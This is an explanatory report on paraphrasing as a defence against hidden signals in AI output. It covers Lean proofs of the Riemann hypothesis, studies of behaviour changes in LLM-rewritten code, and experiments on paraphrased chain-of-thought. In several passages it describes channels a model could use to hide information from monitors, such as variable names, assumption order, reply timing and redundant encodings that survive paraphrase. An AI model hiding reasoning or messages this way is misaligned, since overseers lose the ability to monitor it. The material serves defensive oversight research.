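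The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much the text of a proof can change. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean across 175,187 files. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version rewritten in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein (2026) checked both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and found that the five theorem statements are identical and that the short version passed six proof checkers.

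Sernau and colleagues also posted a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines, nearly four times as long as the compact one. Both editions prove the same theorems, so they are equivalent for the checker, but a person who wants to follow the argument may need the extra lines.

Even a readable Lean proof is not an explanation. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no conventional paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the November 22 draft still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. The theorem was certain before anyone had a complete account of the argument in ordinary mathematical prose.

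### Passing on only the statement and the verdict

If the receiver needs only the theorem, it is safest to leave out the proof. The first model submits its proof to the checker, and the next model or person receives only the formal statement and the result of the check. Langley (2026) says in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, it matters only that a proof exists. He adds two practical exceptions: some proofs need a structure that is easy to update when the code they verify changes, and some take too much memory to check.

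This removes far more hidden information than paraphrasing can. If each of 17 million lines contained one free yes-or-no choice, the proof could carry 17 million bits, or about 2 megabytes, while the verdict carries one bit. The model could still hide information in its choice of statement, for example in the variable names or the order of the assumptions, unless the receiver wrote the statement in advance. It might also encode information in how long it takes to reply.

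A model that receives a verified theorem without the argument behind it can apply the theorem, but it can't reuse the method or learn from a failed attempt. The approach also works only for claims that can be stated formally, which excludes most plans, measurements and hedged conclusions.

The receiver also has to know what the statement means. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

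People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof checker will still accept the proof. For example, if a statement accidentally assumes both n < 3 and n > 5, any conclusion follows.

A wrong definition can change what a theorem means even if its statement stays the same. If a file defines "prime" as "odd and greater than 1", Lean will accept a proof that 9 is prime. Checking definitions can take a lot of work. The Xena post mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A paraphraser should therefore have no access to the definitions. Otherwise, someone has to check them again after each rewrite.

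The theorem verified in Lean may also not be the one the reader has in mind. In October 2026, OpenAI published 290 mathematics papers with accompanying Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader told only that "the proof checks in Lean" could easily assume that the main theorem had been verified.

The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case, because experts had already vetted its statement in Mathlib. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers put this statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Readers can therefore check what was proved by reading this file and the definitions behind it, without reading the 17 million lines of code.

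The checker can also have faults. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura, who created Lean, reports that AI agents are very effective at finding these faults, including in the kernel, the part of Lean that verifies proofs. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command runs them all. A false proof would have to get past every kernel, which is much less likely if different people wrote them in different programming languages.

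## Code rewritten by a language model

A Lean proof with a broken step fails its check, but an ordinary program with altered behaviour usually still runs. The change may go unnoticed until the program receives an input on which the two versions differ. Most evidence on how often this happens comes from research on refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. Researchers have a language model make a program simpler, tidier or faster, then check whether it still behaves as before. Paraphrasing has a different purpose, but it must also preserve the program's behaviour.

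### How a rewrite changes behaviour

The table shows six invented rewrites in Python, all of which would look reasonable to a reviewer.

| What changes | Original | Rewrite | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | `age >= 18` | `age > 17` | An age of 17.5 passes only the second check |
| Evaluation order | `ok = valid(x) and save(x)` | `a = valid(x)`, `b = save(x)`, `ok = a and b` | The rewrite saves x even when x is invalid |
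| Shared data | `return sorted(xs)` | `xs.sort()`, then `return xs` | The rewrite also reorders the caller's own list |
| Division | `int(a / b)` | `a // b` | For −7 and 2, the results are −3 and −4 |
| Exceptions | `prices[item]` | `prices.get(item)` | For an unknown item, the original stops with an error and the rewrite carries on with no price |
| Empty input | A loop that starts at 0 and keeps the largest value | `max(xs)` | For an empty list, the original gives 0 and the rewrite stops with an error |

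In the second row, the original code runs `save(x)` only if `valid(x)` is true. Naming each result usually makes code clearer, but here it makes `save(x)` run even when `valid(x)` is false. The change to shared data is hard to catch because the function still returns the right list. The fault appears in other code that relied on the original order.

Several of these rewrites replace unusual code with a more familiar pattern. *SWE-Hub* (2026) describes a system that uses this tendency to create realistic bugs. It hides the body of a working function and has a model write it again, and the new version often misses cases such as empty lists. A paraphraser can see the original code, but the more heavily it rewrites, the closer its task comes to writing the function from scratch.

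Even a one-line function can change in a way that ordinary tests miss:

```python
def last_items(xs, k):
    """Return the last k items of xs, for k from 0 to len(xs)."""
    return xs[len(xs) - k:]
```

A paraphraser could plausibly replace the last line with `return xs[-k:]`, which is shorter and more common. In Python, a negative position counts from the end of a list, so `xs[-2:]` means the last two items. For the list [4, 7, 9], the two versions return the following:

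| k | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [9] | [9] |
| 2 | [7, 9] | [7, 9] |
| 3 | [4, 7, 9] | [4, 7, 9] |
| 0 | [] | [4, 7, 9] |

The first three tests pass. The fourth fails because −0 equals 0, so `xs[-0:]` starts at the beginning of the list and returns the whole list. A program that used this function to choose which messages to delete would delete every message when the requested number was zero.

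Programmers often judge tests by their coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. This function has only one line to run, so any single test gives full coverage, even if nobody has tried k = 0.

### Rewrites checked by fuzzing

The most direct evidence comes from *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026), which tested six models on 364 Python solutions to programming problems. The solutions came from HumanEval and MBPP, which contain single functions, and APPS, which contains whole programs. Each model rewrote each solution twice, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler, for a total of 4,368 rewrites.

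They used differential fuzzing instead of relying on existing tests. They generated 2,000 inputs for each function and 1,000 for each whole program, within limits that GPT-4 had proposed and people had checked. A single mismatch made a rewrite count as not equivalent. They excluded rewrites that failed to compile or timed out, which left 3,538.

| Collection | Existing tests per problem | Rewrites analysed | Not equivalent | Not equivalent but passed all tests |
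|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 (22.1%) | 69 |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 (25.3%) | 42 |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 (32.1%) | 91 |
| All | | 3,538 | 933 (26.4%) | 202 |

GPT-4o had the lowest share of rewrites that were not equivalent, at 18.6%, followed by Olmo-3 (21.7%), Qwen-2.5 (22.0%), CodeLlama (26.2%), StarChat2 (34.2%) and Codestral (35.1%).

The existing tests missed about a fifth of the altered programs in every collection. APPS has seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP, but its tests missed a slightly larger share. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the extra tests exercise the same paths through the program. (The published counts for APPS are slightly off, because 100 problems could yield at most 1,200 rewrites, so the comparison between collections is less certain than the overall rate.)

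The 26.4% excludes 830 rewrites. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns against presenting results for programs that compile and run as results for everything a model generated. If all the excluded rewrites counted as failures, the rate would be about 40%. An operator would notice most of those failures, though, because a crash or hang is easier to spot than a wrong answer.

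This rate also wasn't measured on paraphrasing. Requests for speed or simplicity can lead a model to change the method or drop special cases, so a paraphraser told to keep the method might do less damage. However, the prompts told the models to return the original if they could not change it safely, and any unchanged copies counted as equivalent. A paraphraser that returned the original would leave a hidden signal in place.

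The two prompts led to almost the same failure rate overall, about 26%. But GPT-4o, the best of the six models, changed a program's behaviour less often when simplifying it (9–20% of programs, depending on the collection) than when trying to speed it up (20–29%). All six models are now old, and the five open ones are small, with 13 to 32 billion parameters.

### Why unit tests give better results

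Studies that rely on unit tests, which check small parts of a program, report fewer failures. In *From Human to Machine Refactoring*, Midolo, Tramontana and Di Penta (2026) had a model refactor 100 Python classes (groups of related functions and the data they share) ten times each. The paper calls the model GPT-4o but lists the version as the smaller GPT-4o mini. On average, 84.4% of the rewritten classes passed all their tests, and 80% of the classes passed in all ten runs. About 11% never passed, so generating several versions did not help with those.

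One of the failures was in a hotel booking program. The original function has three cases. If a guest tries to check in to more rooms than they booked, it refuses. If the numbers match, it removes the booking, and if the guest takes fewer rooms, it reduces the booking by that number. The rewrite moves these steps into neatly named helper functions but only checks whether the two numbers are equal. A guest who booked two rooms and asks for three is no longer refused, and the program records a booking for −1 rooms.

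The tests, which run 98.2% of the branches in the original classes, caught this mistake. But as the one-line example showed, tests with high coverage can still miss important inputs.

Weak tests explain only part of the difference between Dristi and Dwyer's results and those of Midolo and colleagues. In Dristi and Dwyer's data, the 202 altered programs that passed the tests make up 5.7% of all the rewrites. About 79% of the rewrites would have looked correct under tests alone, compared with 74% under fuzzing. If the tests missed about a fifth of GPT-4o's altered programs, as they did overall, about 85% of its rewrites would have passed, almost the same share as Midolo and colleagues found for the smaller model. The two studies therefore agree better than they appear to from their headline figures, and much of the remaining gap comes from the weaker models in Dristi and Dwyer's average.

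Other comparisons also found large differences between models. *Refactoring with LLMs* (Chen Kuang Piao, Paul and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on textbook examples of 61 types of refactoring. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded completely on 48 types and GPT-4o mini on only 14, although in some of the failed cases the model may not have made the requested change. In *RefactorAssist* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet did significantly better than StarCoder2, an older open model, but every model still often changed the code's behaviour.

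The highest figure, 99.99% correctness for Java, comes largely from the way it was calculated. *Code Refactoring with LLM* (Tapader, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports it for a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had trained further on ten examples. For each input, the model wrote n = 5 versions, of which e were wrong. The score, Correct@k, is 100% if k is no more than n − e, and (n − e)/k otherwise. The researchers averaged the scores for k from 1 to 5.

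This average overstates the share of versions that work. If three of the five versions are correct, the scores are 100%, 100%, 100%, 75% and 60%, which average 87%, although only 60% of the versions work. In the setting that scored 99.99%, only 98.67% of the Java versions compiled, so at most 98.67% could be correct. The original programs also do not vary in length or complexity within each language, which suggests that the test used a single short program per language. Such a narrow test cannot establish how safely models rewrite Java in general.

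Asking another model to compare the two programs would not fully replace fuzzing. In tests of *DIFUZZI* (2026), a fuzzing tool, model judges caught nearly all the programs that differed from the original by one deliberate edit. But they caught only 51–82% of non-equivalent pairs of independently written programs, while the tool caught 92%. A heavily reworded program may be closer to an independently written one, because so much of its structure is new.

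### Current models

It is not clear that failure rates have fallen. Nobody seems to have repeated Dristi and Dwyer's test with current models, and the closest recent study still found frequent changes in behaviour.

In *FrontierRefactor*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to make 60 programs faster without changing what the programs do. The models worked as agents, meaning they could run the code and revise it many times before submitting it. Each model made three attempts at every program. A submission had to match the original program on every hidden check, including those on error messages and exit codes.

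| Size of the task | Median lines of code | Behaviour preserved, same language | Behaviour preserved, new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small function | 48 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Module | 186 | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Package | 1,420 | 86.5% | 32.6% |
| Whole repository | 14,280 | 95.4% | 74.1% |
| All | 420 | 86.5% | 57.0% |

Rewrites in the same language are the better guide to paraphrasing, and 13.5% of these changed the program's behaviour. The rate for small functions was 20.4%, at the low end of GPT-4o's 20–29% when it tried to speed up code. The lack of a clear improvement is more striking because the newer models, unlike GPT-4o, could test their work. But the newer models' tasks were different and probably harder. Wang and colleagues selected them from real projects in seven languages because there was room for a real gain in speed. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4o on identical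 tasks.

Within the same language, results were no worse for larger programs. An agent that speeds up one part of a repository can leave most of the code unchanged, which a paraphraser trying to remove hidden signals could not do. For the same reason, the good Python results in DELEGATE-52 are weak evidence about free rewording.

Many failures were small. In one package that handles network addresses, a rewrite passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks but broke some obscure rules about dividing up networks. Such a program would work for most users, and its fault could go unnoticed for a long time.

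### Files and repositories

A rewritten file can work on its own and still break other files that use it. For example, if a paraphraser renames a function from `load` to `read_file` and updates only the uses in the same file, any other file that still calls `load` will fail.

*When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) examined whether refactoring one file affects others in 15 open-source Java projects. Five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, refactored 150 files, both with a single prompt and with a system that split the work into stages. The prompts listed the functions that other files used, with instructions to preserve them. Of the 1,455 complete rewrites, 106 (7.3%) removed something that another file appeared to need. Only 103 of the 150 files had any detected users, so the rate among those files was probably closer to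 11%. The staged system did not do significantly better than the single prompt.

The paper classifies 93.8% of the rewrites as high risk, but this figure comes from a screening rule and is not a defect rate. Five changes to the imports or types that a file uses are enough to trigger the rule, even if all of them are harmless. The paper's 19.9% figure for possible changes in behaviour comes from a program that looks for altered conditions and error handling without running the code.

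Waseem and colleagues obtained clear test results for only 65 rewrites, of which 60 passed. The 7.7% failure rate therefore has a wide 95% range, roughly 3–17%. The team also did not compile the rewritten projects. Someone reviewing only the changed lines would struggle to find these problems. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) notes that both people and models can miss a change in behaviour when it depends on code outside the lines they see.

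Failure rates are much higher when the whole project has to change. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on moving 20 repositories to a new language, framework, platform or build tool, in 520 attempts. The models actually made the move in 340 attempts, but only 88 of these passed every fixed check (about 6,500 per repository on average). Six other agents then had an hour each to find a difference the checks had missed. They found one in 60 of the 88, in a median time of 17 minutes.

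In one case, the original program, written in the programming language Go, accepted a date with a comma before the fraction of a second, but the version in Zig treated the same date as ordinary text. In another, a rewritten database left behind a temporary file that the original would have deleted. Whoever wrote the fixed checks had not thought of either difference.

These moves change far more than a paraphraser would, so the 5.4% of attempts that passed every stage does not predict the success rate for paraphrasing. In *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), which uses real refactorings that average 11.5 files, the best model completed 41.2%, though a failure could also mean that the model did not finish the refactoring. Hong and colleagues' more useful finding is that a rewrite that had passed thousands of checks was still more likely than not to contain a difference that an intensive search could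 find within an hour.

### What tests do not check

Tests and fuzzing would not detect a lost comment. Dristi and Dwyer instructed the models to output no comments, so a rewrite could lose every explanation in the original and still count as equivalent. Removing comments removes any signal hidden in them, but it could also remove information a monitor needs, such as the comment "skips the permission check".

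A model can remove or change comments without such an instruction. Waseem and colleagues cite earlier work on short Python programs in which a model removed some comments and translated others. The comments that remain can also become less accurate. For example, a model could shorten "should be safe to run twice" to "safe to run twice", which removes the uncertainty, and no test would detect the change.

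New names can be misleading too. Changing `timeout_ms` to `timeout` throughout a program leaves its behaviour the same but hides that the value is in milliseconds. In the hotel example, the rewrite introduced a function called `is_correct_room_number`. The name suggests that it checks which room the guest has, but it compares how many rooms the guest wants with how many they booked.

Midolo and colleagues measured readability with a program that scores code on its comments, names and layout. The average score fell only slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 70.7% of the classes scored lower. They call the difference statistically insignificant because they tested only whether readability had improved. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.038 to −0.010, so a small decline is likely. Such scores only roughly indicate whether people understand the code.

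Documentation can also disappear from the finished product. In Hong and colleagues' study, five models changed the build tool of a cryptography package, and all five lost the package's long description. The software passed the other 380 checks, but its public web page would have been blank. The loss was caught only because someone had thought to include a check that compared the description.

Ordinary tests may pass even when code is missing. *SWE-Refactor* (2026) describes rewrites with empty functions that compiled, passed the tests and failed only a separate check of the code's structure. *REFINE* (2026) checked whether rewrites kept important statements that stop a program or report a failure when something is wrong, and found that only 57.1% did. The rate was identical for every model, so it may reflect a quirk of the checker or the source files. Still, tests with normal inputs would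 pass without these statements, which take effect only when something goes wrong.

Tests that compare only outputs also miss slowdowns. In Wang and colleagues' study, 19.3% of all submissions behaved correctly but ran more slowly than the originals, even though the models' task was to make the code faster, which is not a goal of paraphrasing. One image-processing program took about 30 times as long.

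## How paraphrased reasoning affects a model's answers

Researchers can check the final answer a reasoning trace leads to, even though they can't run the trace like a program. If a model works from a paraphrase of its reasoning and still answers correctly, the paraphrase probably kept what the model needed. If the model does worse, the paraphrase may have removed something it needed or made the reasoning harder to use.

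Researchers test how paraphrased reasoning affects a model's answers in two ways. In a replacement test, they interrupt a model partway through a problem, replace its reasoning so far with a paraphrase and let it continue. This shows how well an existing model performs when it continues from wording it didn't generate. In a training test, they paraphrase thousands of finished reasoning traces, train one copy of a model on the paraphrases and another on the originals, and compare the two. The trained models run without a paraphraser, so this test shows whether a model can learn to reason equally well in the new wording.

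An operator could also show the paraphrase only to a monitor and leave the model with its own notes. The model's accuracy then stays the same, but it can still use any signal hidden in those notes.

### Three causes of lower accuracy

| Cause | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden signal is gone | The model marked one method with numbers and another with dashes, and now every list has numbers | Plant a known signal and check whether removing it lowers accuracy |
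| Content is gone | The paraphrase changes a figure or skips a step | Put the lost content back and repeat the test |
| The style is unfamiliar | The paraphrase is correct but looks unlike the model's usual notes | Train the model on harmless text in the new style and repeat the test |

In an invented example, a model solves 90% of problems when it works undisturbed. It solves 84% when a program stops it after every paragraph and returns the same text, 78% when the program returns a paraphrase, and 81% when researchers first correct the errors in the paraphrase. The interruptions therefore lower the score by 6 points, and the lost content lowers it by 3. The remaining 3 points could be due to style, a hidden signal or both, which these controls can't separate.

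Training the model on the new style would help separate the two explanations, but not completely. If the model regains the 3 points, the unfamiliar style may have caused the loss, or the model may have learned to manage without the signal that paraphrasing removed.

Interrupting the reasoning can substantially lower performance even without paraphrasing. In Roger's exploratory run, splitting the reasoning into tagged blocks reduced the model's MATH score by 7%. One remedy suggested in the discussion under his post is to train the model on its own traces, cut into blocks, before paraphrasing the blocks as it works.

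### Replacing a model's notes

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) give the most detailed figures on replacement in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They tested nine open-weight reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems. Each model had already solved every problem once.

The team cut each trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model without special training in reasoning, then rewrote everything before the cut. The original model continued from the paraphrase eight times, and the team counted how often it reached the right answer. Qwen paraphrased only once per attempt, so everything after the cut was in the original model's own words.

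A model that has solved a problem once may fail it the next time, so 100% is too high a baseline. A better baseline is the result of another of the team's interventions, in which Qwen added the next step without changing the existing trace. The table shows the results for mathematics. The last three columns give the difference from this baseline in percentage points, and a negative number means the model did better with the paraphrase.

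| Model | Added step at 10% | Paraphrase at 10% | Drop at 10% | Drop at 50% | Drop at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1% | 79.1% | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 86.3% | 11.1 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3% | 77.9% | 15.4 | 9.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 18.9 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0% | 81.3% | 17.7 | 7.8 | 2.9 |
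| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 91.9% | 91.3% | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8% | 83.2% | 15.6 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6% | 99.5% | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4% | 99.1% | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Average | 96.0% | 86.5% | 9.5 | 4.8 | 2.2 |

The average combines two very different groups of models. EXAONE, QwQ and Phi lost little or nothing, while the other six models lost 6 to 19 points at the earliest cut. The paper concludes that larger models generally recover better from interventions, but size doesn't explain these results. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 15.6 points, while QwQ, which is the same size, lost 0.3. The five R1-Distill models learned to reason by imitating traces from a single model, DeepSeek-R1, which might have made them dependent on its style. But Nemotron, which is not one of the five, lost the most.

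On the science problems, the average drop at the earliest cut was 11.6 points. R1-Distill-Llama-8B did worst, with 55.5% after a paraphrase and 79.8% after an added step.

Paraphrasing may sometimes have helped. On the logic problems, the smallest model scored 72.8% after an early paraphrase, compared with 56.9% after the team inserted a wrong step and 59.9% after they garbled one step with random characters. The other models in its family did worse after the paraphrase than after the wrong step. The paraphraser is about 20 times as large as the smallest model, and the team asked it for a rewrite with "no logical gaps", so it may have repaired some of the reasoning. If so, a monitor that saw only the paraphrase would overestimate the model.

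### Why the accuracy fell

Content lost in paraphrasing probably explains only a small part of the drop. GPT-5.1 compared 100 originals from each field with their paraphrases and judged the reasoning equivalent in 93% of the mathematics pairs, 92% of the logic pairs and 98% of the science pairs. Science had the highest rate of equivalence but a larger average drop than mathematics. Even if every faulty mathematics paraphrase had led to a wrong answer, that would account for only about 7 points, but five models lost 11 or more at the earliest cut.

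The timing of the paraphrase supports the same conclusion. Paraphrasing at the 90% mark did the least damage, even though it rewrites nine times as much text as paraphrasing at the 10% mark and so has more chances to lose a step or a signal. This isn't conclusive, because a trace that is 90% complete often already contains the answer, leaving the model little to get wrong.

In another test, the team had one model continue a trace that a different model had started, and the result also makes a hidden signal less likely. R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 94.0% of problems when it continued its own traces and 93.8% when it continued QwQ's, counting a problem as solved if at least five of eight attempts succeeded. If R1-Distill-Llama-8B depended on a private code in its own wording, it should have done worse with QwQ's traces. The result also suggests that a change of author alone does not confuse the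 model, so the paraphrases must have lacked something that both models' traces had.

Von Recum and colleagues think paraphrasing affects the models by removing expressions of doubt. Reasoning models often write "Wait, is that right?" and recheck a step. Using a classifier, the researchers found doubt about earlier reasoning in 15.3% of sentences in unaltered traces, but only 6.8% in the paraphrases. The models then continued in the same confident tone, expressing doubt in 7.6% of the next 20 sentences. All the other interventions made the models express more doubt than usual.

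Confident models also stopped sooner. After a paraphrase, seven of the nine wrote traces 22–62% shorter than their originals. The other two wrote more than three times as much, though one of them, Phi, did so after every intervention. A model that expresses no doubt about a wrong step may not check it, and so may finish early with a wrong answer.

To test whether doubt helps, the team added the word "Wait" after each intervention on the logic problems. This raised the share of problems that models solved in at least five of eight attempts by an average of 3.0 percentage points after an early paraphrase, but made almost no difference after a late one. The modest gain wasn't specific to paraphrases, since "Wait" helped about as much after a paragraph from Wikipedia. One added word may be too little to restore a habit of doubt that the paraphraser has removed from the whole trace.

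This explanation doesn't easily account for QwQ, whose traces were 44% shorter after paraphrasing but whose accuracy on mathematics didn't fall. Some models evidently need fewer expressions of doubt in their reasoning than others, or less text.

Removing "Wait, is that right?" from a trace changes its meaning as well as its style, because the phrase indicates how far the model trusts a step. The paper treats the loss as a change of style because the paraphrases kept the mathematical steps, but without the doubt the trace sounds more certain than the original, as it did when hedges were made firmer in Roger's traces. Better instructions might therefore prevent much of the drop in performance. A further experiment could tell the paraphraser to keep every expression of doubt and test whether the six affected models recover.

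The team also trained a simple classifier to tell paraphrased reasoning from original reasoning using each model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads. The classifier's accuracy reached 99.6% in the later layers. The activations therefore reflect the difference in style, but this doesn't show that the difference causes wrong answers.

### Training on paraphrased traces

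Roger's main experiment avoids the problem of unfamiliar wording by training the model on the paraphrases. He took 10,000 correct mathematics traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. He then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, the version before it learned to reason, on the original traces and another on the paraphrases. On 1,500 samples from MATH, the copy trained on paraphrases scored only slightly lower.

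Several variations gave similar results. Four weaker base models did much worse overall, but it made little difference whether they learned from originals or paraphrases. Accuracy was slightly lower when Roger split the traces into chunks and had the paraphraser rewrite each one separately. This could be a sign of a hidden signal, since separate rewriting makes the style less consistent and should disrupt such a signal more. But the chunked version was also at a disadvantage, because Roger did not exclude traces whose length changed by more than a quarter, as he had in the main experiment, where they made up roughly 10% of the total.

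He also checked whether the models needed the reasoning. A copy trained to answer without any reasoning did poorly, and one of the weaker models did no better when it learned to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. The benefit therefore comes from what the trace contains, not just from the extra computation of writing more text.

In another test, Roger deleted random words from the training traces of one of the weaker models. Deleting 5% lowered its accuracy slightly and deleting 20% lowered it a lot, but the effect was about the same for originals and paraphrases. If the originals had contained a fragile encoding that the paraphrases lacked, the deletions should have hurt the originals more. Roger considers this test ambiguous, because base models struggle to learn from badly damaged text of any kind.

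### A bound on encoded reasoning

In the discussion under the post, Roger estimated the most that hidden reasoning could have added to the model's accuracy. Suppose it adds E percentage points and paraphrasing removes a share s of them. The accuracy gap between the two copies is then g = sE, so E = g/s. After reading the paraphrases, Roger said he would be very surprised if they had broken less than a fifth of the links between wording and reasoning. If s is at least 0.2, E is at most 5g. He put this limit at about 7 points, which implies a gap of about 1.4 points.

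Reasoning adds more than 50 points in total, so on this estimate hidden reasoning accounts for at most a seventh of the benefit. The estimate depends heavily on the gap, and Roger said that a 5-point gap on a new model would worry him a lot, since hidden reasoning could then add as much as 25 points, or half of the total.

Sampling error makes the bound looser than it looks. If both copies scored around 80% and the samples were independent, the gap would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. The true gap could then be almost 4 points, which would raise the bound to almost 20.

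The assumption that paraphrasing breaks at least a fifth of any code is harder to defend. Anwar and colleagues paraphrased six planted signals using a light prompt based on Roger's, and three survived intact. For signals like those, s is close to zero and the formula gives no useful limit. Two of the three were semantic, and Roger agreed that paraphrasing would not remove a signal carried by the meaning. He guessed that this kind of encoding is as rare in current models as the kind that relies on wording.

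A code could also contain enough repetition to survive partial damage. Suppose a trace repeats one hidden bit in five places, and the paraphraser replaces each copy with a coin toss 20% of the time. Each copy is then wrong 10% of the time, but a model that takes the majority of the five is wrong less than 1% of the time, so it keeps almost all of the benefit.

There are other ways to get a small gap even if the original model did use hidden reasoning:

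- The paraphraser could have preserved the code. Both models came from Anthropic, and one commenter suggested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might already know a code that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used. Roger thought this very unlikely but wanted to see results with other paraphrasers.
- Hidden reasoning could have helped the original model discover good solutions during its training. Once those solutions were written out, a second model could learn them without the code.
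- The test may have used the wrong kind of problem. The model had plenty of room to write out its working, so it had little need to compress anything into a code. Roger agreed that traces with a tighter limit on length would be worth testing.

Despite these gaps, the result is evidence against a simple code in which the model's answers depend on particular words or list styles. Anthropic's later test on Claude Mythos Preview extends this evidence to a much more capable model, but it has the same gaps.

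### When paraphrasing improves the training data

Paraphrased text can also be easier to learn from than the original. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase human-written solutions, instructing it to keep them correct and add no new details. They then trained smaller models on the originals, the paraphrases, or solutions Gemma had written itself. The table shows the best test accuracy each model reached during training.

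| Model and task | Human solutions | Paraphrased human solutions | Correct model-written solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, mathematics | 17% | 20% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 30% | 37% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Python | 22% | 28% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Python | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Python | 28% | 46% | 47% |

Paraphrasing raised accuracy in all five comparisons. Some of the smaller gains could be chance, since the tests used only 500 mathematics problems and about 200 programming tasks, but the 18-point gain for Qwen is too large to be explained by chance.

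The paper's explanation is that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would write. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, provides some support for this. It fell from 3.996 for the original mathematics solutions to 3.873 for the paraphrases. That drop is small relative to the gains, so the paraphrases may also have helped in other ways, such as by spelling out steps that people had left implicit.

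This makes Roger's result harder to interpret. If paraphrasing made his traces 3 points easier to learn from and also removed a hidden signal worth 4 points, the two copies would differ by only 1 point. His traces were probably easy to learn from already, since they came from a close relative of the base model, but the accuracy gap can't rule out such an offset. As a control, one could paraphrase traces that certainly contain no hidden signal and measure how much the new style alone helps or hurts.

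Chandra and colleagues also found that models can learn from faulty reasoning. Gemma-2-2B scored 19% on the mathematics test after training only on solutions with wrong final answers, compared with 17% after training on correct human solutions. Many of the wrong solutions contained mostly sound steps and a small error.

In a harsher test, correct model-written solutions were replaced with thoroughly flawed ones that contained invented formulas and false lemmas. Accuracy fell from 23% to 18% when a quarter of the data was flawed, and to 8% when all of it was.

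If corrupting a quarter of the data this badly lowers accuracy by only 5 points, a paraphraser's occasional errors may not have a noticeable effect. This could be why Roger's model did so well on paraphrases that described correct results as wrong.

### Scoring individual traces

Training two copies of a model is too slow for routine checks. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) propose a faster measure called paraphrasability. They let a model reason and answer, then paraphrase the whole trace and calculate the model's probability of giving the same answer after reading the paraphrase. The model writes no further reasoning, so it has no chance to correct a problem.

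If p is the probability of the answer after the original trace and q is its probability after the paraphrase, the score is

(log q − log p) / −(log q + log p).

A score of 0 means that paraphrasing made no difference. A score near −1 means that paraphrasing made the answer much less likely, which could be a sign that the model relied on the exact wording.

The logarithms make the score hard to interpret on its own, as these calculated examples show:

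| Probability after original | Probability after paraphrase | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | −0.54 |
| 99% | 90% | −0.83 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | −0.82 |

In the last row, the model is almost certain of its answer both times, yet the score is worse than in the second row, where the probability fell by 40 points. Treating every strongly negative score as a warning would therefore produce false alarms for confident models. It is safer to compare a model's scores with those of an earlier version of the same model, as Liu and colleagues did, and to also check the probabilities.

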